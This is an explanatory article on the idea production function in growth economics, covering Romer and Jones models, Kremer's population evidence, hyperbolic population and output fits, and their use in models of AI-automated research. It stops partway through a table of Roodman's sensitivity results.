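# Historical Estimates of the Returns to Idea Production and Their Use in AI Growth Models

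## How economists model the production of ideas

In growth economics, an idea is any instruction that lets people get more out of the same materials, such as a chemical process, a crop variety or a piece of software. Economists relate the flow of new ideas to the effort people put into finding them with an equation called the idea production function. Its parameters determine how much faster technology would improve, and for how long, if the world doubled its research effort. Economists have estimated these parameters from population history, patents and counts of researchers. Researchers who model AI-driven growth now use those estimates to judge whether automated research would accelerate without limit or slow down.

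### Nonrivalry

Ideas are *nonrival*, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves it fully available to everyone else. Most goods are rival. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once.

Paul Romer based a theory of growth on this property. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, uses the example of a firm that makes hard disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a design for a 20-megabyte drive, builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Suppose the firm had also doubled the engineering time, and that 20,000 hours would have produced a 30-megabyte design. With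 twice as much of every input, it would make twice as many drives and each would hold 50% more, so it would produce three times the storage. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of machines or land per person. This gives large populations an advantage. If one person in a thousand does research, a population of a billion has ten times as many researchers as a population of a hundred million, and everyone in it can use what those researchers find.

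The relevant population is everyone who shares the ideas, which is rarely a single country. Jones notes that nobody believes Luxembourg or Singapore grows only from what its own researchers invent. In Romer's model, growth depends on the stock of human capital, meaning education and training, so a larger population grows no faster unless it also has more human capital.

### The equation and its parts

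The idea production function is

dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is research effort, and dA/dt is the improvement in technology per unit of time. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model to fit the record of industrialised economies, and this form of the equation descends from it. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, written g_A:

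g_A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

The level of technology, A, has no natural unit. For a whole economy, researchers usually measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. For a single technology, they might use the number of transistors on a chip. The choice of measure affects the other parameters. For example, using A squared instead of A would double every growth rate and halve the estimated β, even though the technology itself would be the same. As a rule of thumb, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, suggest choosing a measure for which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A.

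Research effort, L, can be either a count of researchers or research spending divided by a wage. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divide spending by the earnings of highly educated workers and call the result the effective number of researchers.

The constant θ determines how much a given amount of effort improves technology from a given level. Its value depends on the units chosen for A and L. A higher θ means a higher level of technology at every date, but θ does not affect the long-run growth rate, as the next derivation shows.

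The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when current research effort rises by 1%. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the ideas found that year. If λ = 0.5, it produces only about 41% more, since the square root of 2 is about 1.41. Values below 1 allow for duplicated work, as when two teams race to the same discovery, and for projects that more researchers cannot speed up. Erdil and colleagues call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

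Finally, β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When the level of technology is 1% higher, the same research effort produces a growth rate about β% lower. If β is 3, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth rate from a fixed research effort to an eighth (1/2³ = 1/8), so with λ = 1, keeping growth steady would take eight times as many researchers.

Some papers use φ (phi) for 1−β, which makes it easier to see how past discoveries affect the absolute size of new ones. When β is between 0 and 1, φ is positive, so earlier discoveries help and each researcher adds larger increments to A over time. The increments still grow more slowly than A, so the percentage growth rate falls. When β is above 1, φ is negative and even the absolute increments shrink.

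### Steady growth

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate n. Technology can also grow at a constant rate only if L^λ and A^β rise in step, because g_A depends on the ratio between them. L^λ grows at the rate λn, and A^β grows at the rate βg_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort growing 4% a year, technology grows 4/3%, or about 1.3%, a year. Growth tends towards this rate from either side. When technology grows faster than 1.3%, research difficulty (A^β) rises faster than research effort (L^λ), so growth slows. When it grows more slowly, the opposite happens and growth speeds up.

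Research effort must therefore keep growing for technology to grow at a constant rate. Effort can grow faster than the population for a while, as a larger share of people become researchers, but that share cannot exceed 100%, so in the very long run n is the population growth rate. Jones argues that better education does not remove this limit, because twenty years of schooling make a researcher more productive by a roughly fixed amount and years of schooling cannot increase indefinitely.

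Economies can take a long time to reach the very long run, though. US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the 1950s, and by Jones's rough accounting, population growth contributed only 0.3 percentage points of that. The rising share of people in research contributed 0.7 points and longer schooling another 0.5. He expects growth to slow considerably once these sources run out, unless something replaces them.

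### What a doubling of effort buys

The ratio λ/β, written r, is called the *returns to research effort*. It is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort permanently rises by 1%. As the formula above implies, it is also the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort once both rates are constant.

Suppose research effort in the same economy, with λ = 1, β = 3 and effort growing 4% a year, suddenly doubles and then continues to grow at 4%. Technology growth immediately jumps from 1.3% a year to 2.7%, then falls because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Half of the extra growth is gone after about ten years. Growth eventually returns to 1.3%, with the level of technology 26% higher than it would have been, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26.

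The value of r determines the long-run effect of more research effort, but not how quickly it arrives. An economy with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5 has the same r of one third, the same long-run growth and the same eventual gain of 26%. But doubling research effort there raises growth only to 1.9% at first, and the extra growth takes about 27 years to fall by half. Predicting growth in the first decade after a surge of research therefore requires separate values for λ and β.

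### When effort stands still

Holding L fixed isolates the effect of β. The equation then has an exact solution. If technology starts at A₀ and is growing at the rate g₀, then after t years

A = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β)

for any β other than 0, and A = A₀ · e^(g₀t) when β is 0. The sign of β decides among three outcomes. Here is what happens when growth starts at 2% a year and research effort never changes:

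| β | Growth rate after 50 years | Technology after 50 years (start = 1) | Time to first doubling | Time from first to second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.6 | 117 years | 933 years |
| 0 | 2% | 2.7 | 35 years | 35 years |
| −0.5 | 4% | 4.0 | 29 years | 21 years |

When β is above 0, the growth rate falls toward zero, although technology keeps improving without limit. At β = 3, for example, each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before. When β is exactly 0, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.

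With β below 0, each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier. In the bottom row, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The doubling times of 29, 21, 15 years and so on add up to 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years, so the solution goes to infinity 100 years from the start. This infinity need not be literal. If there is a best possible technology, for instance, an economy on this path still accelerates, but it reaches that technology in finite time and stops there.

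Technology grows more slowly when research effort shrinks than when it stays constant. Jones takes the shrinking case seriously because birth rates in many countries are now too low to sustain their populations. If the number of researchers falls at a constant rate, technology approaches a ceiling even when β is 0. With λ = 1, β = 3, initial growth of 1.3% and effort falling 1% a year, the ceiling is about 71% above the starting level.

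### Fully endogenous and semi-endogenous models

Romer's equation for new designs is the special case λ = 1 and β = 0. Models with β = 0 are called *fully endogenous* because choices inside the model, such as how many people do research, set the long-run growth rate. In such a model, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate of technology permanently. A permanent government subsidy for research therefore raises growth permanently.

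Romer acknowledged how much depends on assuming β = 0, writing that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose this value partly because it made the algebra easier and partly because he saw no recent evidence that research opportunities were running out. He added that whether they were running out was an empirical question that his kind of theory could not settle.

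Growing populations create a problem for models in which the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. If the number of researchers rises exponentially, the growth rate must rise exponentially too. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, calls this prediction sharply at odds with what happened in the twentieth century. Bloom and colleagues find that US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has held steady or declined.

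Jones addressed this problem in 1995 by letting β be positive, which makes his model *semi-endogenous*. Growth in these models still comes from research that people choose to do, but the long-run growth rate is λn/β, and the theory usually takes n as given. In that case, a research subsidy speeds up growth for a while, which raises the level of technology, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

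Several economists tried to keep permanent effects on growth without predicting runaway growth. In the models of Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others, a bigger population creates more kinds of product, so researchers spread over more product lines and the number working on each line stays the same. Jones shows that this works only if product lines multiply exactly as fast as people. If they multiply more slowly, research per line rises and growth accelerates again. If they multiply faster, research per line falls and long-run growth again depends on population growth alone. These models also need β = 0 within each product line, so they depend on two exact values, while Romer's depends on one.

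A model that works only at one exact parameter value is fragile, which is a good reason to prefer the semi-endogenous class. The reason is weaker over a human lifetime, because when β is positive but small, growth fades so slowly that the two classes are hard to tell apart. Jones considers an economy whose technology growth is falling from 2% a year toward a long-run rate of 1%. Growth gets halfway there, to 1.5%, in 14 years if β = 3 but takes 203 years if β = 0.2.

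Semi-endogenous models also make an exact assumption, that population grows in strict proportion to its size. Jones defends this assumption by arguing that reproduction does work this way, with one cell becoming two and two becoming four as long as there is food. He sees no comparable mechanism for ideas or schooling.

### Why AI enters

In a modern economy, better technology does not by itself increase the population, although before industrialisation it often did, because better farming fed more people. The growth of human research effort is therefore determined outside the equation, and if β is above 0, technology cannot grow faster than λn/β in the long run.

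Machines that do research would change this, because people can build more of them as output rises and make each one more capable as technology improves. Growth in A would then increase L. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea production function to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. With a fixed number of human researchers and no AI researchers, progress accelerates only if β is below 0. The paper then adds a second loop, in which more efficient algorithms yield more capable AI systems that help find the next improvement. Progress can then accelerate even when β is positive, if this loop is strong enough to outweigh it.

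Machines have long been taking over parts of research. Jones points to computers, lasers and the internet, and observes that US growth has not risen as they spread. But he concedes that growth might have fallen without them.

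## Population growth as evidence that more people produce more ideas

Before industrialisation, better technology mostly increased the food supply, which allowed the population to grow. If more people also produce more ideas, a population should grow faster as it gets larger. World population followed roughly this pattern for much of history. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer modelled this feedback and tested the model on population estimates going back a million years.

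Kuznets (1960) first linked people to ideas, in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*. He supposed, for illustration, that 0.05% of people are born geniuses. A larger population would then have more geniuses and produce more knowledge, as long as it educated and equipped them equally well. He also expected each genius to achieve more, because discoveries in chemistry help physicists and because creative work flourishes where many people are in close contact, as in large cities. In the idea production function, this means he expected λ to be above 1. He had no measure of the stock of knowledge, and he called his argument "clearly venturesome".

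The demographer Ronald Lee combined population and technology in a single model in 1988. In his model, better technology lets the population grow, as Thomas Malthus held, and crowding forces people to adopt better methods, as the economist Ester Boserup had argued. Kremer kept this loop but replaced Boserup's mechanism with Kuznets's. He reasoned that if necessity drove invention, rising incomes should have slowed it, but invention and income growth sped up together. He also changed the equations. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that population in Lee's equations can grow ever faster without reaching infinity, while in Kremer's it reaches infinity at a finite date.

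### From technology to people and back

Kremer starts with an economy that makes output Y from technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land. Let s be land's share of output. With the amount of land counted as 1,

Y = A · P^(1−s)

Income per person is Y/P, or A · P^(−s), so it falls as more people share the same land. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of s for a poor farming economy. At that value, doubling the population without any new technology cuts income per person by 21%.

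The Malthusian part comes next. Population rises when income per person is above some fixed level, ȳ, and falls when income is below it. Kremer assumes at first that this adjustment is immediate. Population then always stands at the level where A · P^(−s) equals ȳ, which is

P = (A/ȳ)^(1/s)

With s at one third, a 10% improvement in technology raises the population by 33%, since 1.1³ is about 1.33, and leaves income per person unchanged. In general, population grows 1/s times as fast as technology. Some independent evidence supports this half of the model. The economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor found that the societies that took up farming first had the highest population densities before industrialisation, while incomes stagnated. But Collins, in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*, warns that not all density figures are suitable for measuring technology.

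In the simplest version of the other half, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Technology therefore grows in proportion to population, g_A = θP. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, and with the whole population standing in for research effort. Population growth, g_P, is then

g_P = (θ/s) · P

In the equation, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and population becomes infinite at a finite date.

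The same steps work for any λ and β. Technology now grows at the rate θ · P^λ · A^(−β). Since income stays at ȳ, the level of technology must be ȳ · P^s, and substituting this for A gives

g_P = (θ/s) · ȳ^(−β) · P^(λ−βs)

The scale exponent is therefore B = λ − βs, where s is land's share. If the population doubles, more people are looking for ideas, so the flow of ideas rises by a factor of 2^λ. But the economy could only have fed twice as many people if technology had already improved by a factor of 2^s, a 26% improvement when s is one third. That improvement makes ideas harder to find, which reduces the flow by a factor of 2^(βs).

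Diminishing returns to research therefore slow progress much less in a Malthusian population than in a fixed group of researchers. With a fixed group, progress accelerates only if β is below 0. In the Malthusian case, B is positive whenever λ/β, the returns to research effort, is larger than s. If λ = 1 and s is one third, β = 1 gives B = 2/3, and growth stays hyperbolic. B falls to zero, making growth exponential, only when β reaches 3. Kremer also considers economies that build up capital, where land's share, s, might be only a tenth, so that β = 1 gives B = 0.9.

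### World population over a million years

Kremer's main dataset has 37 intervals between 1,000,000 BC and 1990. The population figures before 10,000 BC come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, those from 10,000 BC to 1900 from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most later ones from the United Nations. For each interval, Kremer compared the average growth rate with the population at the start. If technology had improved at a steady rate unrelated to population, the growth rate would have been the same at every population level.

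Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more population growth a year, with a standard error of 0.026. The intercept was close to zero, as the simple model predicts, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The slope was 0.537 when he used only the intervals after 200 BC. Giving more weight to long intervals, whose averages are less noisy, produced slopes of 0.50 for the full period and 0.55 after 200 BC, and population accounted for 62% and 79% of the variation, respectively. A regression on 11 intervals of roughly 200 years each gave a steeper slope of 1.11, which Kremer had expected because growth speeds up considerably within intervals that long.

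He also got positive slopes of 0.50 to 0.82 from three other sets of world estimates. The populations of Europe, China and India grew faster when they were larger, although population size accounted for only 30% of the variation in China's growth.

The table compares some of Kremer's growth rates with what a slope of 0.524 implies.

| Start of interval | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth implied by the slope |
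|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139% | 0.026% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The slope matches population growth well between 1500 and 1900. In the millennium after 5000 BC, though, the population grew about 13 times as fast as the slope implies. The 92% fit mostly reflects recent centuries and is barely affected by this error, because the actual and implied growth rates were both tiny compared with modern ones.

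In an early draft, *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) found no strong relationship between population and its growth rate before 1400. He also found no sign of hyperbolic growth in data up to 1500, and the curve he fitted to those data would have put the world's population in 2000 below one billion. Kremer had anticipated the objection and pointed to averages over longer periods. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. Growth did speed up before industrialisation, but the biggest jump came with farming, and growth only doubled between the last two periods although many times more people were alive. One or two great inventions would explain these averages about as well as a steady effect of population, even before allowing for how rough the ancient figures are.

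The relationship broke down after the 1960s, when population growth peaked at about 2% a year and then slowed even as population kept rising. Kremer explains the change by dropping the assumption that population adjusts immediately to technology. Population can grow only so fast, while technology improves faster and faster as the number of people rises. Eventually population grows more slowly than technology improves, so income per person rises. At low incomes, this leads to more surviving children, but beyond some point richer families choose to have fewer, and population growth falls.

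Kremer found a break around 1970 in the unweighted data but little sign of one in the weighted data. The break is much clearer now. With almost 8 billion people in 2020, the slope implies population growth of about 4% a year, but Roodman puts the actual rate at 1%. The Malthusian half of the loop no longer holds, so B describes past population growth and cannot be used to project future growth.

### Separating λ from β

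Kremer also estimated B instead of assuming it equals 1. He did this with and without the last two intervals, which begin in 1970 and 1980 and may reflect falling birth rates. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | All intervals | Without the last two |
|---|---|---|
| Long intervals weighted more | 1.03 (0.08) | 1.22 (0.11) |
| All intervals weighted equally | 1.43 (0.12) | 0.91 (0.10) |

Dropping two of the 37 intervals raises the estimate in one row and lowers it by a third in the other. Kremer advises treating the numbers with caution, because a wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well. Roodman also objects that the method treats the errors in different intervals as independent, even though a plague or a war reduces the population and so changes growth in every later period. The standard errors are therefore hard to trust, and the regressions support only a rough estimate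 of B around 1.

Even an exact value of B would not determine λ and β separately. If s is one third, B = 1 is compatible with λ = 1 and β = 0, but also with λ = 0 and β = −3. In the second case, population has no effect on invention, and technological progress speeds up because each discovery makes the next ones easier.

Kremer rules this out with modern data. At β = −3, doubling the level of technology makes it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such acceleration. He argues that any negative β would have produced a larger acceleration in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, when growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year. Since growth did not rise by that much again, he concludes that β is at least 0. It follows that λ is at least B, which is about 1.

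This conclusion assumes that β was the same in the Stone Age as in the twentieth century, and that research effort rose in proportion to population. Kremer admits that β could have been strongly negative until recently, but he finds it implausible that discoveries became less helpful to one another just as science became more systematic. If a growing share of people had the schooling, leisure or contacts to invent things, research effort rose faster than population, and the true λ is lower than Kremer's reasoning implies.

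He also offers a way to estimate both λ and β. If modern technology grows at its long-run rate of λn/β, where n is population growth, then technology growth of 2% a year and population growth of 1% imply that λ is twice β. Combining this with B = 1 and s = 1/3 gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. But this calculation again uses population in place of research effort, and US research effort has grown far faster than the population. Using the growth of research effort for n would make λ much smaller relative to β.

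Another objection concerns countries such as India and China, which were populous but, in recent centuries, not especially inventive. Kremer answers partly that countries share ideas. He also allows that poor people may have less chance to invent. Suppose each person's research productivity rises with income to the power δ. If the population suddenly grows without new technology, there are more potential inventors, but each is poorer and less productive. Total invention falls only if δ is above 1/s. With s at one third, research productivity would have to rise faster than the cube of income.

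Even then, the long-run prediction still holds. In the model, population grows over millennia only because technology has already improved, so income per person and research productivity stay the same while the number of potential inventors rises.

### Regions separated by rising seas

Regions that exchanged ideas count as a single case, so Kremer looked for regions that had been isolated from each other. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. The people in these places then had almost no contact with one another until around 1500 or later. If all the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have invented more.

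In a Malthusian economy, better technology leads to a larger population, so the two would go together even if extra people contributed nothing to invention. Comparing regions by land area avoids this problem because technology does not change a region's area.

The table shows Kremer's figures for about 1500. The last column gives the densities he calculated from the simple model, after setting research productivity so that the model matches the Old World's density.

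| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² | Model's density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by area. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and had boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had none of these, and by Kremer's account they could not make fire. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If area made no difference, the chance of this order would be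 1 in 24 for the four regions still inhabited, and 1 in 120 for all five.

The densities fit less well. The model correctly predicts that densities in Australia and Tasmania stay close to their starting levels, but its prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density. It also assumes that population growth rises by about 3.4 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the slope in Kremer's regressions. Kremer suggests that the population in 10,000 BC may have been larger than he assumed, and that sub-Saharan Africa should perhaps count as a separate region. With both changes, the predicted density of the Americas rises to about 0.2.

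With only five regions, anything else that varies with area could explain the ranking. A larger landmass is likely to have more plants and animals worth domesticating and a wider range of climates. More than half of Australia is desert. Birchenall, following the geographer Jared Diamond, argues that Eurasia had better natural endowments than the Americas, and that a fairer comparison is between the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa. Both run north to south across the equator, and both had few species suited to farming. Africa had more people and faster population growth after the start of farming, yet it had no large cities south of the Sahara when Europeans arrived. Teotihuacán, in Mexico, was already among the world's ten largest cities in the year 400.

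However, cities are only one sign of technology, and sub-Saharan Africans smelted iron while people in the Americas did not. Birchenall also uses genetic diversity to argue that most humans lived in Africa before farming, yet farming began later there than elsewhere. He acknowledges that a population can also be genetically diverse because it is old. His comparisons weaken Kremer's case but do not reverse it.

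Another problem is that people in the smallest regions may have lost skills rather than invented fewer new ones. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled a society in which learners copy the most skilled member, usually doing slightly worse and occasionally better. In a large group, someone is likely to surpass the person they copied, but in a small group skills can decay. Kremer notes that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools. If skill loss explains the results for Tasmania and Flinders Island, only three regions remain to test whether more people invent more, and three regions would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. Archaeologists also dispute the Tasmanian case. According to a review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things, including clothes and canoes.

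### Tool kits in small societies

Anthropologists have since used larger samples of societies to test the effect of population. They count each society's tools, and often the parts in each tool, instead of measuring how fast people invent, so their results cannot supply a value for λ.

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd compared the fishing gear of ten island groups at the time of early European contact. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, their measure of complexity counted a stick for prying clams off a reef as one unit and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools were more complicated. The number of kinds ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, where 275,000 people lived.

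Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding societies on several continents. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. Rainfall and temperature, which they used as measures of the risk of food running out, added almost no explanatory power. Their sample is four times the size of Kline and Boyd's, but it cannot show whether larger populations led to more tools, since better farming tools also let a society feed more people.

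Hunter-gatherers do not fit the pattern. In an earlier worldwide sample of 20 groups, Collard and other co-authors found no effect of population. Tool kits varied with the risk of food shortage instead. Kline and Boyd replied that such tests do not account for contact between groups, which lets a small band use its neighbours' ideas. Collard and Ruttle's team doubted this explanation because they had found an effect among farmers using the same kind of population figures. They suggested that population might matter only above some threshold, perhaps near 12,000 people, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in the earlier sample. *Risk, mobility or population size?* (Collard, Buchanan and colleagues, 2013) then examined hunter-gatherers in western North America. Its results again favoured environmental risk as the explanation, according to the summary in *Tool use as adaptation*.

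Other researchers reject the population explanation more broadly. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes that the Tasmanian and Oceanian data support Henrich's model. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) challenge the model's use to explain changes in prehistory.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* also reports laboratory evidence against the hypothesis. Successive groups of participants built paper planes after seeing planes made by one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances improved over the generations only among those who saw one predecessor's work. Participants who saw more planes had better examples available, but they may have had too much to remember to copy the best features. The result has little bearing on Kremer's long-run claim because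 in agriculture, unlike in the experiment, people have generations to compare methods and can specialise.

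## Hyperbolic curves fitted to world population and output

Kremer's regressions compare growth rates with population size. Other researchers have fitted a curve to the level of world population or output and extended it to the date when the curve becomes infinite. For population, the best-known date is 13 November 2026, which has now passed. For gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy in a year, Roodman's fit gives a date around 2047.

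### The time left before infinity

Let y be population or output, and suppose that its growth rate is s · y^B, where s is a constant and B is the scale exponent. The amount added each year is then

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

When B is above 0, the easiest way to solve this is to follow y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. Its rate of change is −B · y^(−B−1) · dy/dt. Substituting for dy/dt leaves −s·B, which is a constant, so y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year:

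y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

Here y₀ is the starting level. When the right-hand side reaches zero, y is infinite. That happens at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Since the current growth rate g equals s · y₀^B, the time left is

T = 1/(B · g)

If B is 0.5 and y starts out growing at 2% a year, y reaches infinity in 100 years, as in the earlier example of technology with β = −0.5. After 90 years, y is growing at 20% a year and is 100 times its starting level. If B is 1 and the initial growth rate is the same, y reaches infinity in 50 years.

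If the growth rate of y stays at 2% a year instead of accelerating, and B = 0.5, the formula always gives 100 years left, so the predicted date at which y becomes infinite moves back by one year every year.

In terms of the time left, T, the solution is y = (s·B·T)^(−1/B). This is a straight line when y and T are both on logarithmic scales, which makes it easy to see how well a hyperbolic curve fits the data.

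### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted this curve to world population. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming hazards and improving its living conditions.

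They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from one another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to B = 1.01, so each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. The fitted date was 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%.

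The date applied only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The authors thought people could prevent this outcome by roughly halving the birth rate. Roodman thinks they chose a Friday the 13th as a joke.

The table compares the equation's value for the middle of each year with actual population. The actual figures up to 2019 come from Roodman's dataset. The 2024 figure is a United Nations estimate quoted in HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

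| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth per year on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 6.0% |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 | 13% |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 | 42% |

For three decades, the world had more people than the equation predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, notes that the equation did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. Population fell behind the curve around 1993, according to both IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) and Roodman's figures. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still ahead in 1994, but Roodman's figures show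 a gap of only about 2% that year, small enough to depend on the choice of estimates.

The equation's failure was visible in population growth rates much earlier than in population levels. In the 1960s, population grew by about 2% a year, faster than the curve required, and by 1970 it was 12% above the curve. Growth was already too slow to keep up with the curve in the 1970s, but it took another two decades for population to fall back to it.

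The final rows of the table are biologically impossible, since no human population could grow by 42% a year. Critics raised this objection early on. The curve also fits badly before the period used to estimate it. It gives 28 million people for 5000 BC, whereas the atlas figures Kremer used give 5 million.

### Later fits

Several researchers have since fitted similar curves to longer or newer series. Roodman's list includes Sergei Kapitza (1996), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001), and Andrey Korotayev (2007). Johansen and Sornette used economic as well as population data. These researchers typically solved the equation first and then fitted the solution to population or output as a function of time.

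Roodman objects that they do not describe their methods precisely and do not appear to produce standard errors. A more serious problem is that fitting a smooth curve to dates treats a plague or a war as a temporary error, after which history returns to its original path, when in fact such a shock shifts the whole later path.

### Roodman's stochastic model

Roodman wrote his paper in 2020, using data through 2019, and posted it on a preprint server in May 2026. He prefers output to population because he considers output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His main series for world output begins in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion (4 million people at $400 each) and ends at $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars.

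In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) builds randomness into the growth process itself, for several reasons. Shocks such as the Black Death have lasting effects, and a stochastic model carries them forward. Such a model can also handle uneven gaps between observations, which range from 5,000 years at the start of his series to nine years at the end. He also hoped that adding randomness would make an infinite outcome possible rather than inevitable.

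The model adds two terms to the hyperbolic equation:

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is output, and the first term is growth that accelerates as output rises. The second, δ·Y, allows for steady decay, such as the loss of knowledge or equipment. In the last term, dW is a random shock at each instant and σ scales the shocks. Two histories with the same starting point and parameters can therefore turn out very differently, for example if someone invents the wheel a thousand years earlier in one of them.

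Roodman chose the form of the random term for mathematical convenience. It makes Y^(−B), which falls in a straight line in the simple model, follow a random process that William Feller solved in 1951 and that financial economists also use. Given output at one date, Roodman can therefore calculate the exact probability distribution of output at any later date.

Roodman can therefore estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed history most probable. Given a trial set of values and output in 1940, the model produces a probability distribution for output in 1950. Roodman finds the probability density at the actual 1950 figure, does the same for every other pair of neighbouring observations, and multiplies the results. A computer then searches for the values of s, B, δ and σ that give the highest product. Because ancient figures are less certain, the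 earliest observations count about a third as much as modern ones.

Roodman tested his method on simulated histories in which he knew the true value of B. Its estimates had almost no bias and a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method on the same histories. The test favours Roodman's method because his own model generated the data.

### The estimates

In the preferred fit, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Exponential growth, in which size has no effect on the growth rate, fits the data far worse. Starting from its actual 2019 level, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the possible histories, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side of that date. The probability that it never does is about 10^−69.

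That probability is so small because decay has almost no effect in the fitted model at modern levels of output. Decay outweighs growth only when world output is below about $69 million, roughly a millionth of its 2019 level. From modern levels, output in the model can avoid growing to infinity only through an extraordinary run of bad shocks. But the figure of 10^−69 assumes that the equation is correct and will continue to hold, which is the main thing in doubt, so it does not indicate the real chance of an economic explosion.

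When the simulations start from 10,000 BC instead, the median date at which output becomes infinite is AD 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but those histories vary widely. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one of them and still has not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

Roodman varied the data to see how much the results depended on them:

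| Data used | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
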